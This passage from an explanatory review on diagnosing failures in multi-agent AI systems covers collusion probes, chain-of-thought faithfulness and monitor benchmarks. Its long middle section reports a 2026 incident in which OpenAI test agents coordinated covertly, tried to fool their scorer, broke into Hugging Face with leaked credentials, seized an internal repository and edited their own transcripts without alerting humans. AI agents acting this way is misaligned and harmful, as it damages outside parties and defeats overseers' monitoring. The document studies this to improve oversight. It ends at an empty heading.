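| Concept-based | Patterns inside the model that correspond to one idea | Look for the pattern for "million" while the researcher reads the table |
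| Mechanistic | The internal steps of a computation | Follow how the model combines 42 with its unit |
| Agentic | The agent's written reasoning and its answers to questions | Ask the checker why it approved the figure |
| Stigmergic | Traces that agents leave in their shared environment | Read the earlier versions of the shared notes |

Stigmergy is coordination through marks in the environment, as when ants follow a trail. The stigmergic channel is the most directly relevant to causes between agents. Najarro and colleagues cite an experiment with simulated societies in which researchers used the agents' recorded memories to reconstruct how news had spread, without examining the models' internals.

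*Conversable Complexity* is an argument about how to study artificial life and has no experiments of its own. Its main claim is that groups of language-model agents are unusually easy to interpret because they communicate in ordinary language. That is true of the messages, but Najarro and colleagues accept that written reasoning and self-reports can be deceptive or incomplete, and they recommend combining evidence from several channels.

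Combining channels helps only if they could have disagreed. Suppose the checker reports in its approval, its written reasoning and its later answer to the editor that it verified the figure. One model produced all three, and it could read the first two when it wrote the third. An editor who treated them as three confirmations would repeat the mistake the admission step made with the wire story. The checker's list of tool calls is better evidence, because the instrumentation writes it rather than the model.

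### Does written reasoning show what influenced an agent?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, faithful reasoning should presumably mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (2026) applies such a test to models from several families. Three models almost always acknowledged the hint in their reasoning but almost never in the answer that followed:

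| Model | Hint acknowledged in the reasoning | Hint acknowledged in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

The percentages come from a keyword search, so they indicate a large gap but don't measure it precisely. The gap matters in a multi-agent system because agents usually send one another their answers but not their reasoning. If the newsroom stored only the messages, the editor could lose the only place where the checker mentioned what had influenced it.

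Models from every family acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. A message from another agent can easily act as social pressure, for example when the researcher writes that it is confident about the 42 million. Written reasoning may therefore be least reliable for the kind of influence that an investigator of a multi-agent system is looking for. However, the study tested hints in questions, not messages between agents.

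Measurements of faithfulness also depend on the method used to judge the text. In the same study, a language model that read the reasoning rated 69.7% of cases faithful, while an automatic pipeline that combined text patterns with another model rated 82.6% faithful. On hints that push a model to agree with the user, their ratings differed by 43 percentage points.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the test. In its experiments, three small models answer multiple-choice questions that begin with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the analysis covers only cases where the model switches to the suggested answer. The paper argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns that a keyword search can pick up mentions of a hint that had no influence on the model's reasoning.

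Both objections seem reasonable. If the checker's reasoning gives the steps that led to its approval but leaves out the researcher's confident tone, the account may be accurate but incomplete. The editor could still use it to decide what to test. In the BETA run, the aggregator's reasoning suggests that the rule in its instructions kept the team from choosing DELTA. An investigator could check this by replaying the run from the same point without that rule. If the team then chose DELTA much more often, the reasoning would have identified a real cause.

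### Reading several agents' activations together

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect something from them, such as whether the model is lying. Probes can work only where the monitor can access the model's internals, which rules out most models that companies offer as a hosted service.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, use probes to look for secret cooperation within a group. In their training tasks, four agents discuss a choice and vote, and in some runs two of them have private instructions to steer the vote. A probe gives each agent a score s, which is higher when its activations resemble those of a colluding agent. The monitor then combines the four scores. One of the five methods compares the two highest with the two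 lowest:

S = ½(s₁ + s₂) − ½(s₃ + s₄)

If the scores are 2.0, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.0, S is 1.8, which suggests that two agents are behaving differently from the others. If they are 2.0, 1.9, 1.9 and 1.8, S is only 0.1, although the highest score is the same. Something has raised every agent's score, perhaps the topic of the discussion. A monitor that looked at one agent at a time couldn't distinguish these cases.

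Rose and colleagues measure accuracy mainly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best method for each of four models reached 0.99 or 1.00 on a card game in which two agents hid signals in ordinary conversation. Results were weaker on six other kinds of task, such as reviewing code or framing the news. The best method for one of the models caught 38% of the colluding runs at a threshold that allowed false alarms in 1% of honest runs.

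Rose and colleagues also tested agents that had no instruction to collude. Pairs of agents had to accept or reject each other's work, but a software fault prevented them from sending enough of it to check properly. At least one agent's behaviour counted as collusion in 229 of 480 rounds, but an agent stated this in its written justification or reflections in only two of those. On these rounds, the best of the five methods reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three did no better than guessing. The researchers caution that some agents may simply have judged badly.

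Rose and colleagues would have liked to count a harmful action as collusion only if removing the agents' communication would have stopped it. They dropped this causal condition because checking it requires counterfactual runs, which a monitor can't always carry out. Their working definition requires only that the agents communicated and then acted harmfully. An alarm from the probes therefore doesn't establish that one agent's message changed what another did.

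### Did the agent receive an instruction or act on it?

Probes may not establish even the agent's own decision. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) noticed that in earlier tests every colluding agent had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by recognising the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction and refused it.

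A probe built with Rose and colleagues' method did not distinguish agents that colluded from agents that refused (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman then trained a new probe on examples that included refusals, and it separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00). But its AUROC fell to 0.61 when they removed the instructions and private messages from the text that the model processed, so most of its success had depended on the prompt.

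Mohsin and Rahman found the same weakness in a different kind of detector. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that averages the activations of agents in normal runs and raises an alarm when an agent's activations point in a sufficiently different direction. In that paper's tests on several kinds of attack, the detector reached F1 scores of 0.94 when agents worked in rounds and 0.93 when they worked independently, compared with 0.72 and 0.38 for graph-based detectors. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detection step because the original code wasn't public. Their version flagged 88% of the agents that colluded and 85% of those that refused, but only 19% of agents with no special instruction.

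These detectors can still be useful, because the editor would want to know if an outsider slipped a hostile instruction into the newsroom's system, even if every agent ignored it. As evidence about causes, though, such an alarm is like a vector clock, which shows that a message arrived but not whether the agent used it.

To look for the decision itself, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same prompt and let each one choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices separated colluding from refusing agents with an AUROC of 0.73, so activations contain some information about the decision, but not yet enough for a practical monitor. The best version caught 45% of collusion attempts while raising false alarms in 1% of honest groups. If 10 of 1,000 groups colluded, it would raise four or five correct alarms and about ten false ones.

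Reading the conversation worked less well than using the probe. In 57% of attempts, no colluding agent argued for the group's secret goal in public before the vote. A classifier given the option each agent supported in every round caught only 5% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. But text worked better when Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to released runs in which agents had colluded without instructions and discussed it openly. The probe did no better than guessing on those runs, while a simple count of words reached an AUROC of 0.89.

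One of their experiments changed the activations, which gives stronger evidence than reading them. While the colluding agents were writing, the researchers removed the pattern the probe had learned from the agents' activations. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 41% to 26%, while removing a random pattern had no such effect. Adding the pattern to agents that had refused didn't make them collude. The model apparently uses the pattern when it colludes, but the pattern alone isn't enough to cause collusion.

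### Which record would establish each cause?

Proving that a message never arrived is harder than proving that it did. To show that the checker never received a correction the researcher sent, the editor needs the researcher's message, the checker's complete input, and a rule or request showing that the checker should have received the correction. Without the complete input, the editor can't rule out that the correction reached the checker by another route.

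Agents can also make matching mistakes because they run on the same model. Strictly, this isn't an inter-agent cause, since neither agent changed what the other did, but it can look like one in a log. Suppose two researchers each misread 20 of the same 100 tables. If their mistakes were independent, they would both misread about four tables. If they both misread 15, one may have copied the other, the shared model may find certain tables confusing, or those tables may be hard for any reader. The editor can rule out copying by running the two researchers separately. If a third researcher on an unrelated model then reads most of the 15 tables correctly, the shared model is a more likely cause than the difficulty of the tables.

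Extra training can give several agents a common goal that no prompt mentions. Mohsin and Rahman did this by training a model on the replies of colluding agents, with their instructions removed. Agents using the retrained model voted for the group's secret goal 96% of the time, while agents using the original model never did. A log of messages and prompts would not explain the difference, but a record of each agent's model version would point to the cause. The probes also distinguished the retrained agents from others, with an AUROC as high as 0.995. However, at the threshold set on earlier runs, the more accurate probe also flagged 21% to 28% of honest groups. It may also have detected the style of the training replies rather than a goal.

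Communication through an unlogged channel is the hardest cause to rule out. If two agents behave alike and the records show no message between them, only a complete log of what crosses the system's boundary could show that they didn't communicate.

The records in the middle column of this table would show that each cause was present. The last column gives the further test needed to show that the cause changed what an agent did.

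| Possible cause | Records that would show it was present | Test of whether it made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Content of a message | The exact text, its sender, and the input that the receiving model actually processed | Replay from the moment of receipt with the text changed |
| Missing message | The information the sender had, the receiver's complete input, and the rule or request that made the message necessary | Replay with the message delivered |
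| Shared state | Each version of the entry, who wrote it, and which version each agent read | Replay with the earlier or corrected version |
| Common training | The model and version behind each agent, including any extra training, and each agent's answers when it works alone | Give the same inputs to an unrelated model |
| Unlogged channel | A complete log of network, file and process activity at the system's boundary, matched to individual agents | Replay with the channel closed |

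## What did investigators learn from the records of the agents that attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to message one another. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had designed these agents as a team, so no framework recorded which agent had asked another for what, and investigators had to work that out afterwards.

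Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how they investigated the agents during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26.

### An attack that nobody planned

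OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. Starting July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment. But they all fetched software from the same internal repository, and some discovered they could leave text there for other agents to read.

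Many agents had a reason to look for help, since OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts, the records of their actions and reasoning, and to reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. Much of the agents' work went into getting past this check, which OpenAI wasn't running.

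Some agents aimed to find clues on Hugging Face about the scorer. On July 10, one of them found account credentials left exposed online and shared them on the board. The attack grew quickly the next day. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period joined in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

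### Matching messages to agents

The investigators had a copy of the message board from July 20. That part of the repository held about 20 million entries, but only 1.2 million began with the letters "zz", which agents put at the start of their messages, probably to make them appear first in a listing. Most of the "zz" entries were fragments of files, since an agent had to split a file into hundreds or thousands of entries to post it. Reassembling the fragments left about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a few thousand less certain ones.

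The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The transcript of an agent that posted a message usually contains the tool call that wrote it, and the transcript of an agent that read the board contains the text that came back. By matching the two, they could link writer to reader without the trace identifiers that a planned system would have attached to each message.

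These links helped the investigators correct some early mistakes. They first thought "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was a stage of some large project. With more transcripts, they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to the agent that organised much of the group's work. They also became more confident that each name on the board generally belonged to one agent, which they couldn't have learned from the board alone because anyone could post under any name.

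OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their second visit, Wijk and colleagues traced a sample of messages and realised that these transcripts contained only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated the share at roughly 30%. For the third visit, it searched for ExploitGym transcripts that contained the board's address and found 1,196, including some that the investigators already had.

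To check the larger set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search for the origin of each one:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The investigators conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it. The second estimate fits the sample, since 93 out of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 97%. The first is slightly overstated, because the interval for 99 out of 100 begins just below 95%. The check covers only agents that wrote messages, so it provides little evidence about any that read the board without posting.

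### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators therefore looked for entries where an agent learned the time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They then estimated times for the entries in between by assuming they were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 10:00 at entry 100 and 10:20 at entry 140, they would assign 10:05 to entry 110.

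They tested this by hiding a known time and estimating it from the other known times. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst estimate was off by about nine hours. Most tests were easy, however, because known times tend to cluster together.

OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. Ten happened when an agent had seen a clock, and their reconstructed times were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and their estimated times were right to within a few minutes. Ten estimates are too few to reveal rare errors, because even if one estimate in ten were badly wrong, a sample of ten would include none of the bad estimates 35% of the time.

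The links between messages show the order of events when agents were in contact, so times matter most when agents may have acted independently. In one case, three agents seem to have discovered a technique before the agent whose announcement made it popular, but Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that the times they reconstructed are wrong.

### Who influenced whom?

After several hours, the agent that founded the main board decided that its task was impossible, and late on July 8 it posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder concluded in its reasoning that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, but the other agents' transcripts show that they had found its board and worked out for themselves how to post there. If asked how the board began, the founder would probably have given a sincere but wrong answer. Some agents had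 started a different board about five hours before this one, but the founder didn't know about it.

About ten hours after the board began, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget found it. The founder passed on its notes, and the new agent began to coordinate the others. While it was active, this coordinator sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often delegated parts of them, so its work reached more agents than it messaged directly. The investigators read 30 randomly chosen transcripts and found that nine of the agents had received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%, or between 180 and 590 of the 1,200 agents.

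This figure measures how widely the assignments spread, not how many agents would have acted differently without them. Many were already working on the same projects. A replay without the coordinator's messages could have tested their effect, but the investigators couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Even with the model, they would have had to restore hundreds of other agents and the outside services the agents were using.

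The evidence is stronger in some individual cases. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail its own task, then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of other agents. The first agent weighed its remaining budget against the benefit to the group and apparently ran the experiment. Its result alone would have looked like an ordinary failure. The transcripts show that the agent took the request into account before it acted, although it might have kept its promise without the reminder.

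The records helped investigators distinguish agents that invented personal inboxes from agents that copied them. The names on the board alone would have shown only that inboxes were becoming more common. An agent created the first clear example of an inbox on July 9, but nobody ever put a message in it. About five hours later, a second agent had the same idea and described it in its reasoning as a new convention, so the investigators believe it hadn't copied the first. Hours after that, an agent looked at a third agent's new inbox, wrote that it would adopt the convention, and made its own.

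Most agents don't seem to have joined the attack because another agent told them to. AI analysts tagged the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

| Apparent motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Wider access or credentials for shared use | 66 |
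| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these tags carefully. If the tags are roughly right, more agents joined because of news of a promising discovery than because of direct orders.

Based on these records, Wijk and colleagues also think that understanding the scorer was a more important motive for the attack than finding solutions to the test. Their analysts classed it as the main motive for about 60% of the agents in this sample, and getting solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30%. This differs from the usual account. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's August report describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Hugging Face could hardly have determined the motive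 from its own logs, since an agent might download the same file for either purpose.

### What remained uncertain

Most of the transcripts are missing a small amount of activity. Some of it was lost when an agent's environment reset to an earlier state. The investigators estimate that these resets removed 3% to 4% of what agents did after finding the board. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended these runs but don't know which. Because the runs ended there, they can't say what the agents would have done next, or whether the agents would have fooled the scorer they imagined.

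Agents also used channels other than the main board. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the repository, but the investigators didn't check this closely. Some agents exchanged files through outside services or through Hugging Face itself. Searches of the transcripts suggest that these exchanges were a small part of the total, but they couldn't have found a channel used only by agents whose transcripts weren't in the set. Agents had gained administrator control of the repository by July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the board, so they could have deleted or edited messages. The investigators saw attempts to do so in the transcripts, but none succeeded.

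Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out changes they had missed. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts to alter transcripts it observed affected the logs its monitors receive.

The investigators could read only a fraction of the material themselves, so they used AI analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote well over a thousand pages. The model use was free to them but worth about $400,000. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were studying, and one summary didn't make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change as a harmless one. The analysts built a database of about 110,000 messages, far more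 than the agents had sent, probably because it included many that agents had tried and failed to post.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so the investigators relied on a model to report on other copies of itself. They noticed no deliberate lies but aren't confident they would have caught any. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But no human team could have read so much in six days.

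The role of training was outside the scope that OpenAI and the investigators had agreed, so the evidence on it comes only from OpenAI. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents through an official tool. When the company later reviewed the model's reasoning from one training run, it found that unauthorised communication stayed at a fairly constant rate but became more serious, with a sharp rise in agents sharing data they shouldn't have. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training with the official tool and was then strengthened by rewards.

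One event supports the idea that training mattered. On July 6, before the tests that led to the attack, OpenAI replaced the repository with a new copy and, by its own account, erased all the old messages. So the agents that started new boards two days later couldn't have got the idea from old posts there. They may have learned it in training, part of which took place while an earlier board was in use. They could also have worked it out themselves, since they were capable models in a similar situation. To tell which explanation is right, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without the collaboration tool or the old board, then give it the same tasks.

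### Which alarms did people notice at the time?

The outside investigators didn't assess how OpenAI responded to the agents, so most of this timeline rests on OpenAI's own account:

| Date | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| June 27 | A security tool detected scanning of the research network, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the repository as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
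| July 4–5 | Heavy agent traffic made the repository unavailable, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the repository, blocked the weakness and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual requests from accounts linked to the repository | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
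| July 20 | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and realised that the two incidents were probably the same |

The staff who investigated the June 27 alarm came closest to a correct explanation, because they knew about both the message board and the test behind it. But OpenAI says that when the repository failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know the board existed or how much the agents' communication mattered. They treated the outage as a break-in to one service and fixed the weakness the agents had used. Within a day of the restart, agents were posting messages again by another route.

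The three alerts from OpenAI's monitoring systems were for network scanning, a failed service and unusual account requests. None concerned what the agents were telling one another. OpenAI's first alert after the attack began came on July 19, almost eight days after an agent first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. The agents' activity inside OpenAI triggered that alert, and OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack.

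Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected it in the week of July 13, attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents, and analysed it largely with its own AI tools. The disclosure identified the kind of attacker, but investigators linked the attack to OpenAI by comparing records. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the exposed credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI's repository address and the outside storage account also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. These shared identifiers connected two sets of logs that neither company could have fully explained alone.

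Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The company's timeline includes only the alarms that turned out to matter. Outsiders can't judge how much these stood out without knowing how many other alarms OpenAI's staff handled in those weeks.

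A search of all the transcripts found that none of the agents tried to tell a human what was going on, although between three and six considered it.

### What OpenAI has changed

Before the incident, OpenAI mainly monitored its models' reasoning during internal coding work. It has since extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every setting where a model can use tools. The monitors check reasoning, tool calls and sequences of actions for signs of cheating, deception or attempts to bypass security.

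OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and the most serious alarms page them at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that such an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers. Other changes include more sensors on its machines and decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them. A new response plan will treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a possible reason to escalate.

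OpenAI claims that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That seems plausible. About 60 hours passed between the first message on the rebuilt repository and the first leak of data from Hugging Face's servers, and agents described the board openly in their reasoning, with one calling it "a covert mailbox among agents". But OpenAI gives no figures for missed cases or false alarms, and it expanded the system after it knew what had happened.

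The new rule about pausing may matter as much as the new monitors. On June 27, staff had an alarm and a roughly correct explanation, but the test continued. Under the new rule, staff should pause a test after a serious alarm like that one unless they can show it is false. They wouldn't first have to find out who founded the board or how assignments spread, which took the outside investigators three visits and more than a thousand transcripts.

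## How are monitors tested, and what do the tests leave out?

OpenAI's claim that its new system would have caught the attack early rests on a single incident. To find out how often a monitor is right, researchers need many runs and an independent record of what went wrong in each, called ground truth. They get it by asking people to label failures, by breaking something on purpose, or by replaying a failed run with one change.

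### Where the right answers come from

| Source of ground truth | What it can certify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on natural failures | The failure really happened, and informed readers place its origin at this step | Whether correcting the step would have helped |
| Injected faults | A known fault was present at a known place | Whether the fault changed the outcome, and whether real faults look like it |
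| Controlled replay | Changing one step changed how often the run succeeds | Whether other changes would have worked too, and how common such failures are |

People often disagree when they label natural failures. In *Repair or Resample?*, three annotators independently read 536 failed runs and chose the earliest step that a developer could usefully act on. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of the runs, and at least two did in 95.9%, so on average two annotators agreed about 81% of the time. Their agreement on the main type of failure was κ = 0.62. A fourth annotator made the final decision, and in 21% of the runs the final set of failure types differed from the combined set that the first three had proposed. If two diagnosers both matched such labels in more than about 80% of runs, a small difference between their scores would mean little. Like the labels in Who&When, these labels record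 what annotators judged the cause to be from reading.

Injecting faults avoids the disagreement, because the tester knows what changed and where. It also saves researchers from waiting for faults to occur in a live system. Many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous for that, according to *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026). The method can also produce large datasets, such as the 9,533 labelled runs in *Aegis*, which were made by inserting errors into successful runs.

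But a fault doesn't always cause a failure. If a tester changes the researcher's message to 42 million and the newsroom's checker catches it, the final article is still correct. If the article is wrong, the tester needs the same run without the fault to see whether it would have been wrong anyway. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that records both runs, but users have to compare the two traces themselves.

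An injection test also covers only the faults on the tester's list. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests taking the list from the MAST taxonomy. Testers would alter a correct output to imitate each failure mode, and would also replay failures from earlier trials. The replayed failures matter for the newsroom because a test set based on the taxonomy alone would leave out misread tables.

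Replay can show that a step mattered, but it needs uncorrected replays for comparison. When *Repair or Resample?* replayed its 536 failures without a correction, 80.8% of the replays ended in the same failure, compared with 68.0% of full reruns. A single correction at a suspicious step repaired 20.1% of the failures, while the best method that restarted the whole task repaired 6.9% with up to three attempts.

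A failed repair is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the diagnosis may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the correction poor. A successful repair doesn't prove the diagnosis either, since *DoVer* (2025) reports that several different interventions can each repair the same failure. DoVer therefore counts how many failures it repairs instead of how often its diagnoses match a label. On one set of mathematics problems, it repaired 49% of the failures.

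### AgentChaosBench

*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a diagnoser can recognise a known fault. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, covers faults in the tools, connections and checks around the agents, but not reasoning errors such as the researcher's misreading.

The benchmark uses five systems, which write database queries, books, social media posts and web pages, and assess job candidates. The systems have three to five agents each and are built with three different frameworks. All the agents run on the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers gave each system five inputs and ran each input eleven times, once without a fault and once with each of ten faults. This produced 250 faulty traces and 25 controls.

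The researchers introduced faults through an interceptor between an agent and its tools, its model or another agent. They then removed the interceptor's marks from the trace and compared every faulty trace with the clean run of the same input to check that the fault had left a sign. The signs were clear except when the fault was a slow reply from another agent, because the time such replies take varies a lot even without a fault.

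A diagnoser reads one trace and ranks its guesses from eleven options: the ten faults and "no fault". The table shows, for each of two models, how many of the 25 traces for each fault had the right answer among the model's first three guesses. The last row shows how many controls each model recognised as clean.

| Fault | What happened in the run | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | A tool returned an error | 24 | 25 |
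| Agent timeout | A request to another agent timed out | 23 | 20 |
| Slow tool | A tool replied about 15 seconds late | 11 | 9 |
| Slow agent | Another agent replied about 15 seconds late | 7 | 13 |
| Loop | An agent made the same tool call at least three times | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong tool | A call went to a different tool | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong agent | A task went to a different agent | 10 | 3 |
| Context overflow | An oversized reply entered a model's input | 0 | 1 |
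| Corrupted output | The injector altered a tool's reply | 4 | 5 |
| Bypassed guardrail | A safety check approved a request it should have blocked | 1 | 1 |
| No fault | Nothing | 22 | 24 |

Four small models identified the right fault on their first guess in 13.6% to 19.2% of the faulty traces, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 24.8%. A random guess would be right 9% of the time. The models identified the right component in 20% to 31% of the traces with a labelled location, and both the fault and the location in 8% to 22%.

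Two faults that leave an explicit error in the trace, tool failures and agent timeouts, account for 47 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 85 correct entries in the table. On the other eight faults, its first three guesses included the right answer in 19% of traces, while three options picked at random would include it 27% of the time.

Some of these faults may be hard only for language models to detect. Zhang and colleagues checked the 25 loops with a program that looks for three calls to the same tool with the same input, and it found this pattern in every loop. The best of the five language models listed the right fault for only 12 of them. The researchers leave a rule-based detector for future work, so nobody yet knows how many of the ten faults require a language model to detect, or how often simple rules would raise false alarms.

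Trace length doesn't explain the low scores either. The median trace has about 108,000 tokens and the longest about 638,000, so the diagnosers normally saw a summary with one line per span. Each line gave the span's duration, its output size, the number of identical calls and a short preview of the text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 24.8% with the summaries and 21.6% with full traces, which cost 8.6 times as much.

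### Adding a fault-free run

The researchers also gave some models the clean run of the same input for comparison. The share of faulty traces for which the first three guesses included the right answer rose by 3.9 percentage points for the smallest model, 4.9 for the next and 10.7 for Qwen3-14B. The gains were largest for faults that show up in numbers that mean little without a comparison. Qwen3-14B found 55 points more of the context overflows and 35 points more of the slow tools. On corrupted outputs, the models did 5 to 15 points worse, perhaps because two runs can contain different text without either being wrong.

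The clean run didn't help diagnosers find bypassed guardrails at all. Zhang and colleagues say this is because the guardrail also approves a harmless request in the clean run, so a forged approval looks the same as a real one. But this is hard to reconcile with their definition of the fault, which requires a request that the guardrail should block. If the requests broke the policy, a working guardrail would have blocked them in the clean run, and the difference should have been easy to see. If the requests were harmless, the guardrail would have approved them anyway, and no diagnoser could have found a fault from its verdict, so the near-zero scores would reflect the test's design more than the models' ability.

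To catch a real bypass, a monitor would need to have the policy and the full request, and to check independently whether the guardrail should have approved the request.

A newsroom would rarely have a matched clean run, because it doesn't write the same article twice. It could compare today's run with earlier runs of similar articles, but ordinary differences between articles would be mixed with the signs of a fault. The gains from this comparison would probably be no larger than those from matched runs.

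### Testing the agents instead of the monitor

Other researchers inject faults to see whether the agents can cope with them. These tests show which faults are likely to reach the final result unnoticed, but they don't measure a monitor's accuracy.

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, inserted 15 kinds of fault into three systems. They measured robustness as

RS = tasks solved with the fault / tasks solved without it

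Faults in message delivery did little damage. MetaGPT, a system whose agents write software in a fixed sequence, still solved more than 93% of its tasks because it discards duplicate messages and detects cycles. Faulty plans did more harm, reducing its score to as little as 44%. Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables, stayed above 89% with the same kind of fault. Jia and colleagues credit its judging agent, which sends poor answers back for correction. Their explanation is plausible, but the two systems do different jobs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the design from that of the task.

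One of the faults the researchers introduced closely resembles the newsroom checker's. They told the judging agent in Table-Critic to accept every answer without checking it, then inserted errors into the answers. With GPT-5, the system solved only 6.3% of the tasks it had solved before. With DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, it solved 70.6%, because the judge often did not follow the bad instruction. If the newsroom checker's instructions were faulty, switching to a stronger model might therefore lead it to approve more wrong figures.

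*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an error spreads. In the main tests, one Claude agent worked through a chain of sums, each of which used the previous result, and the researchers changed its prompts to imitate faults between agents. When a tool failed, the agent did the sum without it and always recovered. After an ambiguous instruction, it reached the right result 30% of the time. It never recovered from a corrupted earlier value, from conflicting results or from acting too soon, even when the researchers presented the same sums as a loan application. In the loan version, recovery from tool failures fell to 70%.

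Retrying didn't fix those three faults because the cause was still there. Likewise, the newsroom's writer would publish 42 million again if the figure were still in the shared notes.

In a chain of seven steps, these three faults spoiled five later steps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is largely due to the design, since every step depends on the one before. The test also used a single agent, so it can't show how separate agents would react to one another's errors.

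Their most useful result for testing monitors comes from giving one version of the agent the correct earlier value, which a monitor wouldn't normally have. The agent could use this value to repair the chain, and it recovered from 67% of the faults. Without it, the agent recovered from 8%, no better than the ordinary versions. A test can overstate a monitor's ability in the same way, for example by supplying the correct passenger number to a monitor that is supposed to find wrong ones.

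### False alarms when failures are rare

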